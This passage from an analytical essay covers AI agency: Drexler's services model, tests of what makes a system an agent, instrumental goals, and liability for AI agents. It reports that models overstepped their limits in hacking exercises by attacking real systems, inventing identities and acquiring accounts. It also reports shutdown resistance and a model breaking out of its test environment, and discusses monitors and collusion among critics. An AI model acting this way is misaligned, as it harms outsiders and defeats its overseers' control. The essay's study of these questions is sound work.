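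Drexler concedes that in trading and combat, the need for fast reactions can justify giving AI control of tactics. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, people can judge the advice they get, and those in charge will probably want to keep their authority. That last expectation is about human motives, and it fits a government minister better than a tired programmer with a long list of proposed changes to approve.

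Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system to learn and think. An agent can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a hard problem and what to look up. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gave a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

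The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover what the agent is trying to achieve. AlphaGo chose moves but had no aims outside the game. Branwen lists work such as selecting training data and searching for better network designs, much of which Drexler would assign to a development service with a budget and a deadline. Branwen has good reasons to expect systems that act, but those reasons don't show that such systems will have aims beyond the task.

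Alexander was less sure that AI could be highly capable without being an agent. He asked whether a system that chooses for itself what to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first would eventually outperform one that doesn't, and how much agency that ability involves. He expected that there would eventually be pressure to build agents, and admitted that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. By 2023 Drexler had moved partway towards Alexander's view. Drexler still thought that services reduced the value of general agents, but he now considered it likely that people would develop them.

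### Training for tasks and wanting things

Drexler (2025) argued in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that people expect AI to protect itself because the only intelligence they have known is that of animals. Every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so its drive to survive comes before everything else. Developers, by contrast, select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. A model can represent goals and reason about them, but Drexler thinks it does so as part of a task, without any lasting goal that organises the rest of its behaviour. He has since said that the essay's title leaves out important qualifiers.

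He also distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for what she can learn and an adult for what he can do, and in humans the two are hard to separate. AI developers usually train a model and then freeze it. A frozen model can still work at a very high level, and because it doesn't change, it is easier to test than a system that keeps learning.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the kind of task matters more than what the training objective mentions. Long real-world tasks run into unforeseen problems, so a system that reliably finishes them must notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they would start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry,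 filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He also claims, with less argument by his own account, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. A system with the wrong target that is very good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

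Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted the definition but denied that it implies danger. If "wanting X" only means that a system produces good, adaptable plans for X when someone asks for X, then people can change what it wants by asking for something else. The usual arguments about risk require a system with wants that people cannot control. Soares's first claim doesn't establish that, so the risk depends on his second claim.

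The vaccine plant example shows where Drexler can agree with Soares. In the version with services, the whole arrangement of services and officials keeps returning to the target after the bankruptcy. By Soares's test, the project wants the plant built, while the purchasing service wants nothing beyond its current order. Officials can still drop the aim when they choose between plans. If they hand that choice to an AI system as well, the project starts to resemble the single agent, however modest its parts are.

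*Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect themselves. Drexler claims that high ability doesn't require such goals. A job with a deadline and a budget rewards using fewer resources, and a plan that includes steps for its own revision gives the system no reason to resist revision. This argument is persuasive for short jobs but weaker for jobs that last months, because the system doing the work has to stay running and keep its access throughout.

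Evidence from real systems supports Soares's first claim better than his second. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Its developers had not expected it to get past this obstacle, but it did so to complete the task they had set, as Drexler would also predict of a system trained for task performance.

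Drexler himself has described ways that AI services could come to behave like agents. He wrote in 2023 that language models can play the part of a system planning world conquest if someone prompts them to, and that competition between AI products creates something like Darwinian pressure that can favour agent-like tendencies over time. Alexander suspected that training might also produce agent-like behaviour. If developers train AI in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo learned by playing itself, it might develop drives much as animals did, and the developers might not recognise them.

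In January 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary of Drexler's report and an essay titled *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Pablo and Leo, 2020). Dropping the assumption that advanced AI will pursue goals removes one argument for expecting disaster, but whoever runs a large collection of services would still need an argument for expecting safety.

### Opposed roles and collusion

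Suppose that some of the plant's services do have bad aims. A design service could hide a flaw, and the critics could agree to say nothing about it. Drexler thinks this is unlikely, because collusion requires the services to cooperate towards a shared improper goal, and the arrangement gives them opposing jobs. Designers compete with one another, and a critic succeeds by finding what a designer got wrong. He adds that the systems should differ in training and knowledge, have few ways to communicate, and keep no memory of earlier rounds, so that a critic can't count on a later favour in return for staying silent.

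If this works, nobody has to prove that any single component is trustworthy. People could also use very capable AI to check other very capable AI, instead of having to choose between weak checkers and blind trust.

A participant in the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggested that engineers could put this into practice by splitting work into small steps, wiping the memory after each one, and passing on only a plain description of the next step, so that a system has nowhere to hide a message. A different company's model would do the checking. The same participant had noticed that GPT-4 could often spot rule-breaking in its own output when given the text in a fresh session without the original prompt. This is one user's observation, but it suggests that a change of role can help even when the weights are identical.

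The trouble is that critics can fail together without colluding. Let r be the share of flaws that every critic misses because all of them learned the same mistaken belief. Suppose that each of n critics misses any other flaw with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that a flaw gets past all of them is

r + (1 − r)qⁿ.

If three critics each miss one flaw in ten and share no blind spot, one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws, about 51 in a thousand get through, and adding more critics barely helps. Opposed roles remove a motive for staying silent, but they can't make a critic see a flaw that its training never taught it to recognise, so Kokotajlo's point about a few big models matters for safety as well as for forecasting.

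### How the 2019 expectations look in 2026

Drexler presented his model as both a description of where AI was going and advice on how to build it. In 2026 he said he was weighing options rather than making predictions, but he also claimed that AI had developed as he described. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, systems with many components have become dominant, and orchestration, meaning software that assigns tasks to models and tools and combines the results, has become central.

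Drexler supports the first claim with a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that compound systems "increasingly" achieve the best results. The statement was almost two years old when he cited it, and it does not show that they dominate. The trend towards such systems is still easy to see. The coding assistant, with its test tools and screening model, is a compound system, and its customers buy it to get tasks done. Drexler also wrote the essay this way. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, picked out and summarised the core ideas of his earlier articles, and he directed the revisions and edited the result.

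The same example shows what Drexler failed to foresee in 2019. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a purpose-built summarising service. Drexler had expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to come from substantially distinct systems, but a handful of general-purpose models now do at least some of the work in many such fields. Kokotajlo described this better. He expected the next steps to be larger language models inside software that lets them act repeatedly towards a goal, which is roughly how companies build AI agents now. He also expected the models to keep learning in use, whereas Drexler still describes training followed by deployment as the normal pattern.

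Barnett was right that shared weights don't turn millions of copies into one actor. Part of his case was that nobody had yet seen copies of GPT-4 coordinate. The same is no longer true of AI agents generally, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR.

Branwen was right that there would be demand for AI agents. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that AI companies are working to make their systems act as agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. Most of these agents still work on a task that somebody has set, such as moving a firm's billing records over a weekend, and Drexler's model allowed for such agents. His prediction that broader agents would offer nothing of compelling value looks much worse. Customers who can describe a result and let the system work out the steps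 don't have to divide up the job themselves, and evidently many will pay for that.

The ministry could therefore build its plant with the kind of models now on sale, using either a single agent or separate systems as designers, critics and monitors. The same weights could serve in both arrangements. Drexler has made a good case that the second is possible and easier to correct. But he has not shown that it will usually be cheaper or quicker, and where it isn't, someone has to decide to accept the extra expense or delay.

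## When an AI system counts as an agent

However the ministry builds its vaccine plant, somebody is likely to ask whether the software is an agent or a tool set up to work like one. The label "AI agent" doesn't answer this, because it only describes the set-up. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several tests, which disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Some help predict what a system will do, and others help decide how closely to supervise it or what kind of thing it is.

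Four cases illustrate the disagreements: a thermostat that turns on a boiler when the room falls below 20 degrees; a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold; a chatbot that answers a single question, such as how to adapt a lasagne recipe for eight people, and then stops; and the coding assistant from earlier, working through a weekend to move a firm's billing records to a new database.

### Agency as a method of prediction

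The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether something is an agent depends on how best to predict it. People can predict a falling stone using physics, but an alarm clock is easier to predict from what its makers designed it to do. Neither method helps much against a good chess program, so a human opponent assumes that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a strong move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his account, anything that people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

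The stance works on a thermostat but adds nothing. We can predict that the thermostat will turn on the heat because it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18, but anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict this without mentioning wants or beliefs. The stance also adds nothing for the protein-folding model. Its developers trained it to find a protein's true shape, so that shape is the best guess about its output.

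The stance helps a little with the chatbot. Someone who supposes that it is trying to be useful will expect larger quantities and perhaps a warning about the size of the dish. The coding agent is the clearest case. Suppose the new database rejects the agent's password. Someone who supposes that the agent is trying to move the records can predict that it will look for another way in, and that it will stop looking once the records have moved. Nobody can work this out from the agent's billions of numerical weights.

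An analyst who takes this stance can rescue any failed prediction by inventing another goal, which is the weakness Allison found in explanations of Soviet missile policy. The stance is a test only if the analyst names the goal beforehand and says what behaviour would count against it.

### What has to be inside

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the philosopher Christian List's three conditions for agency, which also concern a system's states. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. List counts well-organised firms and courts as agents, so the conditions don't require a brain.

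A thermostat meets these conditions if we take them literally. Its sensor registers the temperature, its dial holds the target, and its switch acts on the difference. One can accept it as a minimal agent or require richer states than a dial setting, but then one has to specify how rich. The protein-folding model has far more elaborate representations than a thermostat and still doesn't qualify, because nothing in it encodes how the world should be.

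The chatbot represents many facts about lasagne, but it is debatable whether it has a motivational state, because a trained disposition to give helpful answers could count as one or as a mere habit. The coding agent meets all three conditions more clearly. It has a record of which tables it has moved, a description of the finished job to compare that record with, and tools for doing the remaining work. Much of this is in the instructions, working notes and permissions rather than in the model's weights. The AI system as a whole therefore passes List's test, while the same model without those parts might not.

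### Agency in degrees

A regulator or a customer may care more about how agentic a system is than about whether it counts as an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and derives four dimensions of agency from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from 0, where the system does only what its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to 5, where it performs every task without oversight. They think level 5 is undesirable unless the system's capabilities and effects are tightly limited.

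Efficacy is a system's ability to change its surroundings. It depends on how much the system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical things. A system with a small direct effect on physical things scores 3 out of 5, the same as one with a moderate effect through people.

Goal complexity is 0 for something that pursues no goal. At level 1, the system pursues one goal directly. At level 4, it divides a goal into many parts that it has to balance and put in order, and at level 5 it can also generate new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks and domains the system can handle.

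Here are the results for the four cases, including on the enactivist test explained below. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded other systems, so some of the placements here are debatable.

| Test | Thermostat | Protein-folding model | Chatbot, one question | Coding agent, one weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Works, adds nothing | Adds nothing | Helps a little | Best method available |
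| List's conditions | All three, barely | No motivation | Motivation doubtful | All three |
| Autonomy (0–5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 3 | 2 | 2 | About 4 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Generality | One task | One task | Wide | Wide |
| Enactivist test | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy because it heats a real room directly, while someone has to cook the chatbot's recipe. This ranking is odd as a measure of agency but sensible as a measure of what can go wrong when no person is involved. The coding agent's score is only approximate because it makes direct, lasting changes to a live database, which is neither a simulation nor a physical object in the ordinary sense.

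The protein-folding model is much more sophisticated than the thermostat but counts as less of an agent on List's conditions, on efficacy and on goal complexity. This supports Drexler's claim that a system can have high ability without a high degree of agency. It doesn't show that ability and agency will stay separate in products that companies want to sell, such as the one in the right-hand column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

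### The case that none of them is an agent

Enactivists hold that agency comes from the way living things keep themselves alive. The version Fourie summarises sets three necessary conditions. An agent must produce and maintain its own boundary, so that where it begins and ends doesn't depend on an observer. Its standards of success must come from what it needs to keep existing. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

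A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the conditions for agency. It builds its own membrane, and sugar is good for it because it would die without food. A thermostat does not meet them, because its case is made in a factory, its 20-degree standard is the household's, and nothing happens to it if the room is cold. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* and conclude that current language models are not agents.

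The coding agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, at least for a weekend. But an engineer decided which processes and files belong to it, the customer sets its standard of success, and its continued existence doesn't depend on whether the invoices balance.

The enactivist view of agency is coherent, and it explains why so many people feel that software has nothing at stake. It is much less useful for forecasting, because a system that fails the enactivist test can still work around a rejected password or delete a firm's records. Saying that language models aren't agents therefore gives no reassurance about what they will do, unless it is accompanied by a claim about their behaviour.

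### Why a system might pursue goals nobody gave it

Fourie uses "instrumental goal" to mean a goal that nobody programmed into a system but that helps it achieve one that somebody did program. Money, access and continued operation are useful for many purposes. Writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom therefore argued that sufficiently capable agents with very different goals would tend to seek these same things, and so would resist being switched off. The argument is powerful because forecasters can apply it without knowing an agent's final goal.

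It does need several conditions. Suppose the coding agent could take some extra step, such as using an administrator's account that nobody offered it. Let p₁ be the chance of finishing the job with the step and p₀ the chance without it. Let V be the weight that finishing carries in the agent's choices, and c the weight of everything against the step, including any rule it breaks. Let d be the chance that the goal still guides the system when the step pays off. An agent that weighs things up in this way takes the step if

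d(p₁ − p₀)V > c.

Suppose using the account would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, and V is 10. If the goal is certain to last, the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent won't use the account if its training gives the rule a weight of 5, but it will if the weight is 1.

Most of the argument about AI is about the term d. The chatbot's goal, if it has one, ends with the recipe, so d is zero for any benefit that would come tomorrow. The coding agent's goal has to last all weekend for it to do the work, but may end on Monday. A system that resisted shutdown to secure resources for next year would need a goal that lasted until then. The agent must also represent the obstacle. A thermostat never protects its power supply because it has no representation of losing power.

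Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for persistence, but *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats goal persistence as a dimension of agency, along with independent operation and the rigidity of a system's preferences. It proposes measuring and adjusting agency through the model's internal representations, which could in principle reveal a lasting goal before the system acts on it.

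### Hacking exercises that reached real targets

Some of the best evidence on instrumental goals comes from tests that went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

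In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that fifteen outside systems installed, then used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way it looked for money and acquired an email account, though nobody had asked it to get either. Both fit the definition of instrumental goals, and both served a task somebody had set.

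Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its working notes that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these notes at face value and said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic then tested this explanation by restarting the model from points in the recorded run with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have stopped it. Clearer signs that the target was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate instances of the same model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

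This is a proper use of the intentional stance. "It thinks this is a game" and "it will go on unless the proof is overwhelming" both fit the original run, but they predict different results in the restarts, and the second prediction was more accurate. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had noticed that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In the inequality, evidence about permission raised c for Opus 4.7, while evidence of real harm did little to raise it for Mythos 5. The two models had similar tasks but responded to different evidence, so "Claude's goals" would be too coarse a description for predicting how either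 would behave.

The company also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do to a real target.

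Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and in some of them the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. On this evidence, goals can persist through a day or more of obstacles and produce subgoals that nobody chose. The argument that AI will in general resist being switched off depends on AI having a goal that outlasts the task, and these incidents provide no evidence of one.

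### One hundred and twenty-two runs

A separate incident gives something closer to a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

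In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding.

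Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Counting runs gives a better estimate than counting actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven pooled | 122 | 10 | 8% |

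AI agents went beyond their instructions in 8% of tests, but no individual model in the table had that rate. The pooled figure is an average of the seven models' rates, weighted by how often AISI happened to run each one. If AISI had run them all equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the pooled figure would have been about 3%. The 8% figure would badly mislead someone deciding whether to give Mythos 5 access to a network, and would probably mislead someone considering GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite direction.

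The separate rates are also uncertain. If AISI had divided the 44 remaining runs evenly, each of the five models would have had about nine. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without one about one time in eight. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

Even a rate for one model is an average over conditions. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended solution off limits, which brings p₀ in the inequality close to zero and makes breaking the rules look more worthwhile. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. This is a different count from the nine runs in the table, so the two can't be combined.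 AISI says the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions don't explain everything.

In October Anthropic restarted the recorded attack from a chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The 83% is consistent with the 21% for full runs, because every replay starts in a situation where such an attack is an obvious option, and many full runs never reach one. The higher figure applies to an agent that is already in that situation.

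The lower rates for other models are encouraging, but the reason for them is unclear. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped the newer models, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is the reason, the lower rates apply when a model can tell it is being tested, but a customer needs to know the rate when it can't.

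A usable prediction specifies the model, task, permissions and safeguards, and gives a frequency. For example, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about a fifth of runs when given a hard hacking task, open internet access and no filters, which suggests a similar rate in the next set of similar runs. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Anthropomorphism

Some readers will object to describing what a model wants or is trying to do, because people see minds too easily. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite research from the 1990s in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew the computers weren't human. A word like "wants" can also imply that a model fears death or feels resentment or ambition, without anyone having argued that it does.

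Treating a system as an agent to predict its behaviour doesn't imply that it is conscious. A chess player who says that a program wants to protect its queen isn't claiming that the program feels anxious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that their account doesn't require mental states like those of humans, and give the example of a robot that can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. A forecaster needs to attribute intentions to a system only in an "as-if" sense. As Fourie recounts, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez held that companies have intentions only in this sense, while a person's intentions are literally in a conscious mind.

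Avoiding the vocabulary of agency also makes it harder to predict what a system will do next, because the description leaves out the result its steps are directed at. Someone who calls the July incident a malfunction would expect scattered errors, but the incident was a long series of different steps, each changed in response to the last obstacle and all directed at one result.

Anthropic's first explanation supports part of the objection, because the company treated a model's stated belief as a sincere person's testimony. It found the mistake by restating the belief as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the evidence. Claims that a system has a survival instinct or a grudge need the same treatment. Anyone who makes such a claim should say what the instinct or grudge would make the system do that its assigned task would not.

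### Moral and legal agency

Consciousness, or at least something like human intention, may matter more for blame. Fourie thinks the debate about AI has concentrated on moral agency, which depends on an agent's inner motives and so sets a very high bar. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Moral and legal agency don't always go together, even in people. A child can hold rights but generally can't make binding contracts, while a corporation can make them whether or not it has a conscience.

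Fourie sorts agency into eight types, according to whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He calls three of them conventional, including the legal agency of an adult and of a corporation. Three more are contested, such as the moral responsibility of a nation. The last two, the moral and the legal agency of an individual non-human, are controversial, and an AI system would fall under these. He thinks it unlikely that any AI meets the standard for moral agency. Legal agency doesn't require meeting that standard, so he suggests considering it for very capable systems, in addition to the responsibility of the people who build and run them.

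Legal agency is a status that the law confers, so a system's design does not settle it in any of the four cases. A legislature could in principle let the coding agent sign contracts, much as it lets companies sign them, or refuse to, however well the agent scored on List's conditions.

Fourie considers it mainly because some actions of AI systems may not trace back to any particular human decision. The July runs are a weak example. Nobody told the agent to deceive a maintainer, but AISI could list the human decisions that made the deception possible: open internet access, disabled filters, faulty instructions, and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

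## Counting AI agents and deciding who answers for them

The UK's AI Security Institute could trace what its agents did in July because it had started every run itself. Most people harmed by an AI agent will know much less, and may not know whose agent it was or whether more than one was involved.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A phone app suggests that Claude could speed up the home internet, and the householder agrees. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service built on a model called GPT-7. A group of Qwen agents, which run on a small, cheap, open model, examine the router and look for nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the household's devices, works with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection can improve by 60%.

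Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. One or more AIs had found routers with a known weakness and logged in with factory passwords. The FBI agents call this a felony. The householder asks Claude to investigate. It finds that the Qwens consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that also uses AI, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. The Qwens no longer exist, and nobody admits to starting that Claude.

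### How many AIs were there?

The answer depends on what we count.

| What is counted | Total in the story |
|---|---|
| Instances | At least 25 |
| Models | 3 to 5 |
| Personas the householder met | 2 |
| Whole systems | About 4 |
| Groups with a shared goal | Anything from 1 to the number of instances |

There are eighteen Claudes including the original, one Alexa, and at least two instances each from GPT-7, Qwen and MeshBoost. The Claude that nobody claims could be one of the eighteen or a nineteenth. The named models are Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, but Alexa and MeshBoost may each run on another model.

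A persona is the character that a model presents, and it can differ between instances of the same model. The householder has met two personas, Claude and Alexa. The unclaimed agent also calls itself Claude, but an impostor would do the same, so counting by persona is a poor way to assign blame.

The four systems are the householder's assistant (with its copies and the Qwens it sent out), Alexa, the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost. One could also treat Alexa and the assistant as a single system, since they work together for the same household.

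Counting by goal is the hardest. If every agent was trying to give this house faster internet, there was one group. But Arbel and colleagues also imagine that a criminal bypassed one GPT-7 instance's safeguards and told it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That instance started fifteen Qwens, which set a trap for an innocent Claude. In that version there are at least two groups, although the householder might see much the same records. And if each instance's only goal was to be the one that helped, each would be its own group.

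Even an agreed method of counting agents can give unstable answers. Someone who copies an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation so far. An agent that runs for years may have its weights, instructions and memory replaced one after another, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Researchers also can't yet read a system's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

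In November 2025, Anthropic made a commitment whose value depends on how AI agents are counted. It promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models sometimes act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure only a system whose goals survive with the weights, not one whose goals belong to a single conversation. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy existed, so at least some models seem to behave as if copies matter.

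### The configured system

Engineers who want to prevent a repeat may not need to settle how many agents there were. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, propose studying the whole configured system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model and E is the environment it acts on. U is the user or institution that delegates the task. H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools, handles its passwords and determines when the model needs approval.

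They chose this unit because the same model can behave quite differently in a different harness. They cite research on SWE-agent, a coding agent, which found that the design of the commands and feedback given to a model materially affected its behaviour. Test scores and failures therefore can't be attributed to the weights alone.

In the story, M is Claude 6.1 and H is an app that lets it copy itself and send out other companies' models. E includes every router within radio range, and U is the householder who tapped "Yes". In this breakdown, one obvious fault is that somebody designed an app whose agents could join a stranger's network without asking anyone. The designer can fix that regardless of how many agents there were.

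The defence contractor isn't part of U, because it delegated nothing. Zhu and Cai keep affected people separate for this reason, and say these people need their own ways to be notified, complain and get a remedy.

The configured system is less useful for finding a culprit, because an investigator has to discover U. Zhu and Cai designed this unit for comparing research results, where the researchers know what they switched on. The unclaimed Claude seems to have received prompts from both Alexa and MeshBoost, so it could have had two delegators, or one who was using the other as cover.

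### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues split the investigator's problem into two parts. *Thin identity* ties each AI action to a human principal, the person or company the AI acts for. They compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. *Thick identity* picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it.

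Thin identity is difficult partly because people have reasons to avoid it. Even a careful user may prefer that an agent's actions were hard to trace, in case something goes wrong. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Arbel and colleagues think that thin identity won't be enough. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree, and a law that can punish Walmart but not the employee. Walmart may deserve punishment if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. But often the company couldn't have known what the employee planned, while the employee did know and could have chosen not to kill anyone. Similarly, a user can't check every step an agent takes without losing the time the agent was meant to save.

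This comparison assumes that AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already work around costs and obstacles, and that a legal penalty is one more cost. They invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal incentives. This demonstration doesn't show how reliably agents would respond in real work. When Anthropic replayed its hacking incidents, evidence that an attack was unauthorised made one model more cautious, while evidence of real harm barely changed another's behaviour. Models may respond just as unevenly to the threat of a fine.

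A penalty also has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop Betty from misbehaving, so the law has to tell the twins apart.

Now suppose that each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. Here the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both, although only the structure of their goals has changed, not their bodies. A Brazilian court faced something similar in a paternity case where a DNA test couldn't show which identical twin was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

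Deleting one of the eighteen Claudes as a punishment won't influence the others if each cares only about its own task. If they all share a goal, the deletion hardly matters to any of them, because seventeen remain to pursue it.

### Liability for humans only

Many lawyers would not hold the Claudes themselves responsible. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, wrote in 2015 that the key question was how to divide rights and duties among humans when robots and AI bring benefits or cause injuries.

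Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address a gap in this approach. Much of criminal law, copyright and free speech law depends on intent. Present AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so a person who acts through one might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of state of mind. The standard in negligence law, for example, is whether someone took reasonable care. They regard the programs as technologies and the people who design, deploy and use them as the responsible parties.

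The break-in illustrates the worry about the gap. The American statute the FBI agents have in mind punishes intentional access to a computer without permission. The householder intended only to get faster internet. If the AI agents had no intentions, then nobody intended the access, and there may have been unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network but no crime.

Under an objective standard, a court can ask whether a careful company would have released an assistant that sends agents to log in to strangers' routers, and whether MeshBoost took reasonable care over the access points it listed. The court can answer both questions without knowing how many AIs there were.

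The company might reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of copies, services and passwords. A legal article, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that a developer shouldn't escape a negligence claim merely because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. On that approach, the harm could count as foreseeable because agents sent to look for a better connection might well use one they had no right to use.

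But holding humans liable still requires thin identity. The makers of the assistant, the operators of MeshBoost and whoever started the unclaimed Claude can each say that another party's agent entered the password. A legislature could make the firm that launched the chain liable for everything that followed, so that the victim would not have to trace the chain. In the botnet version, however, that rule could make the provider of the innocent Claude pay for the harm the criminal caused.

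In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would also deny AI systems legal personhood, but would let courts treat some of the systems' conduct as intentional. They separate legal status from attribution and governance. The law firm Jones Walker explains that attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility, for instance to a developer or a user. A court would consider several factors to decide whether an AI system's conduct counted as intentional for a specific legal purpose. Gervais and Nay think this would achieve the practical results that people want from AI personhood.

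In the break-in, their approach could close the gap that Ayres and Balkin identified, and the standard of liability would not have to change. A court might accept the agents' repeated attempts to reach a goal by different routes as evidence of intention. It would then have to decide who should answer for that intention, and the householder has more to fear from that decision than from a test of reasonable care.

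### Identifiers for AI systems

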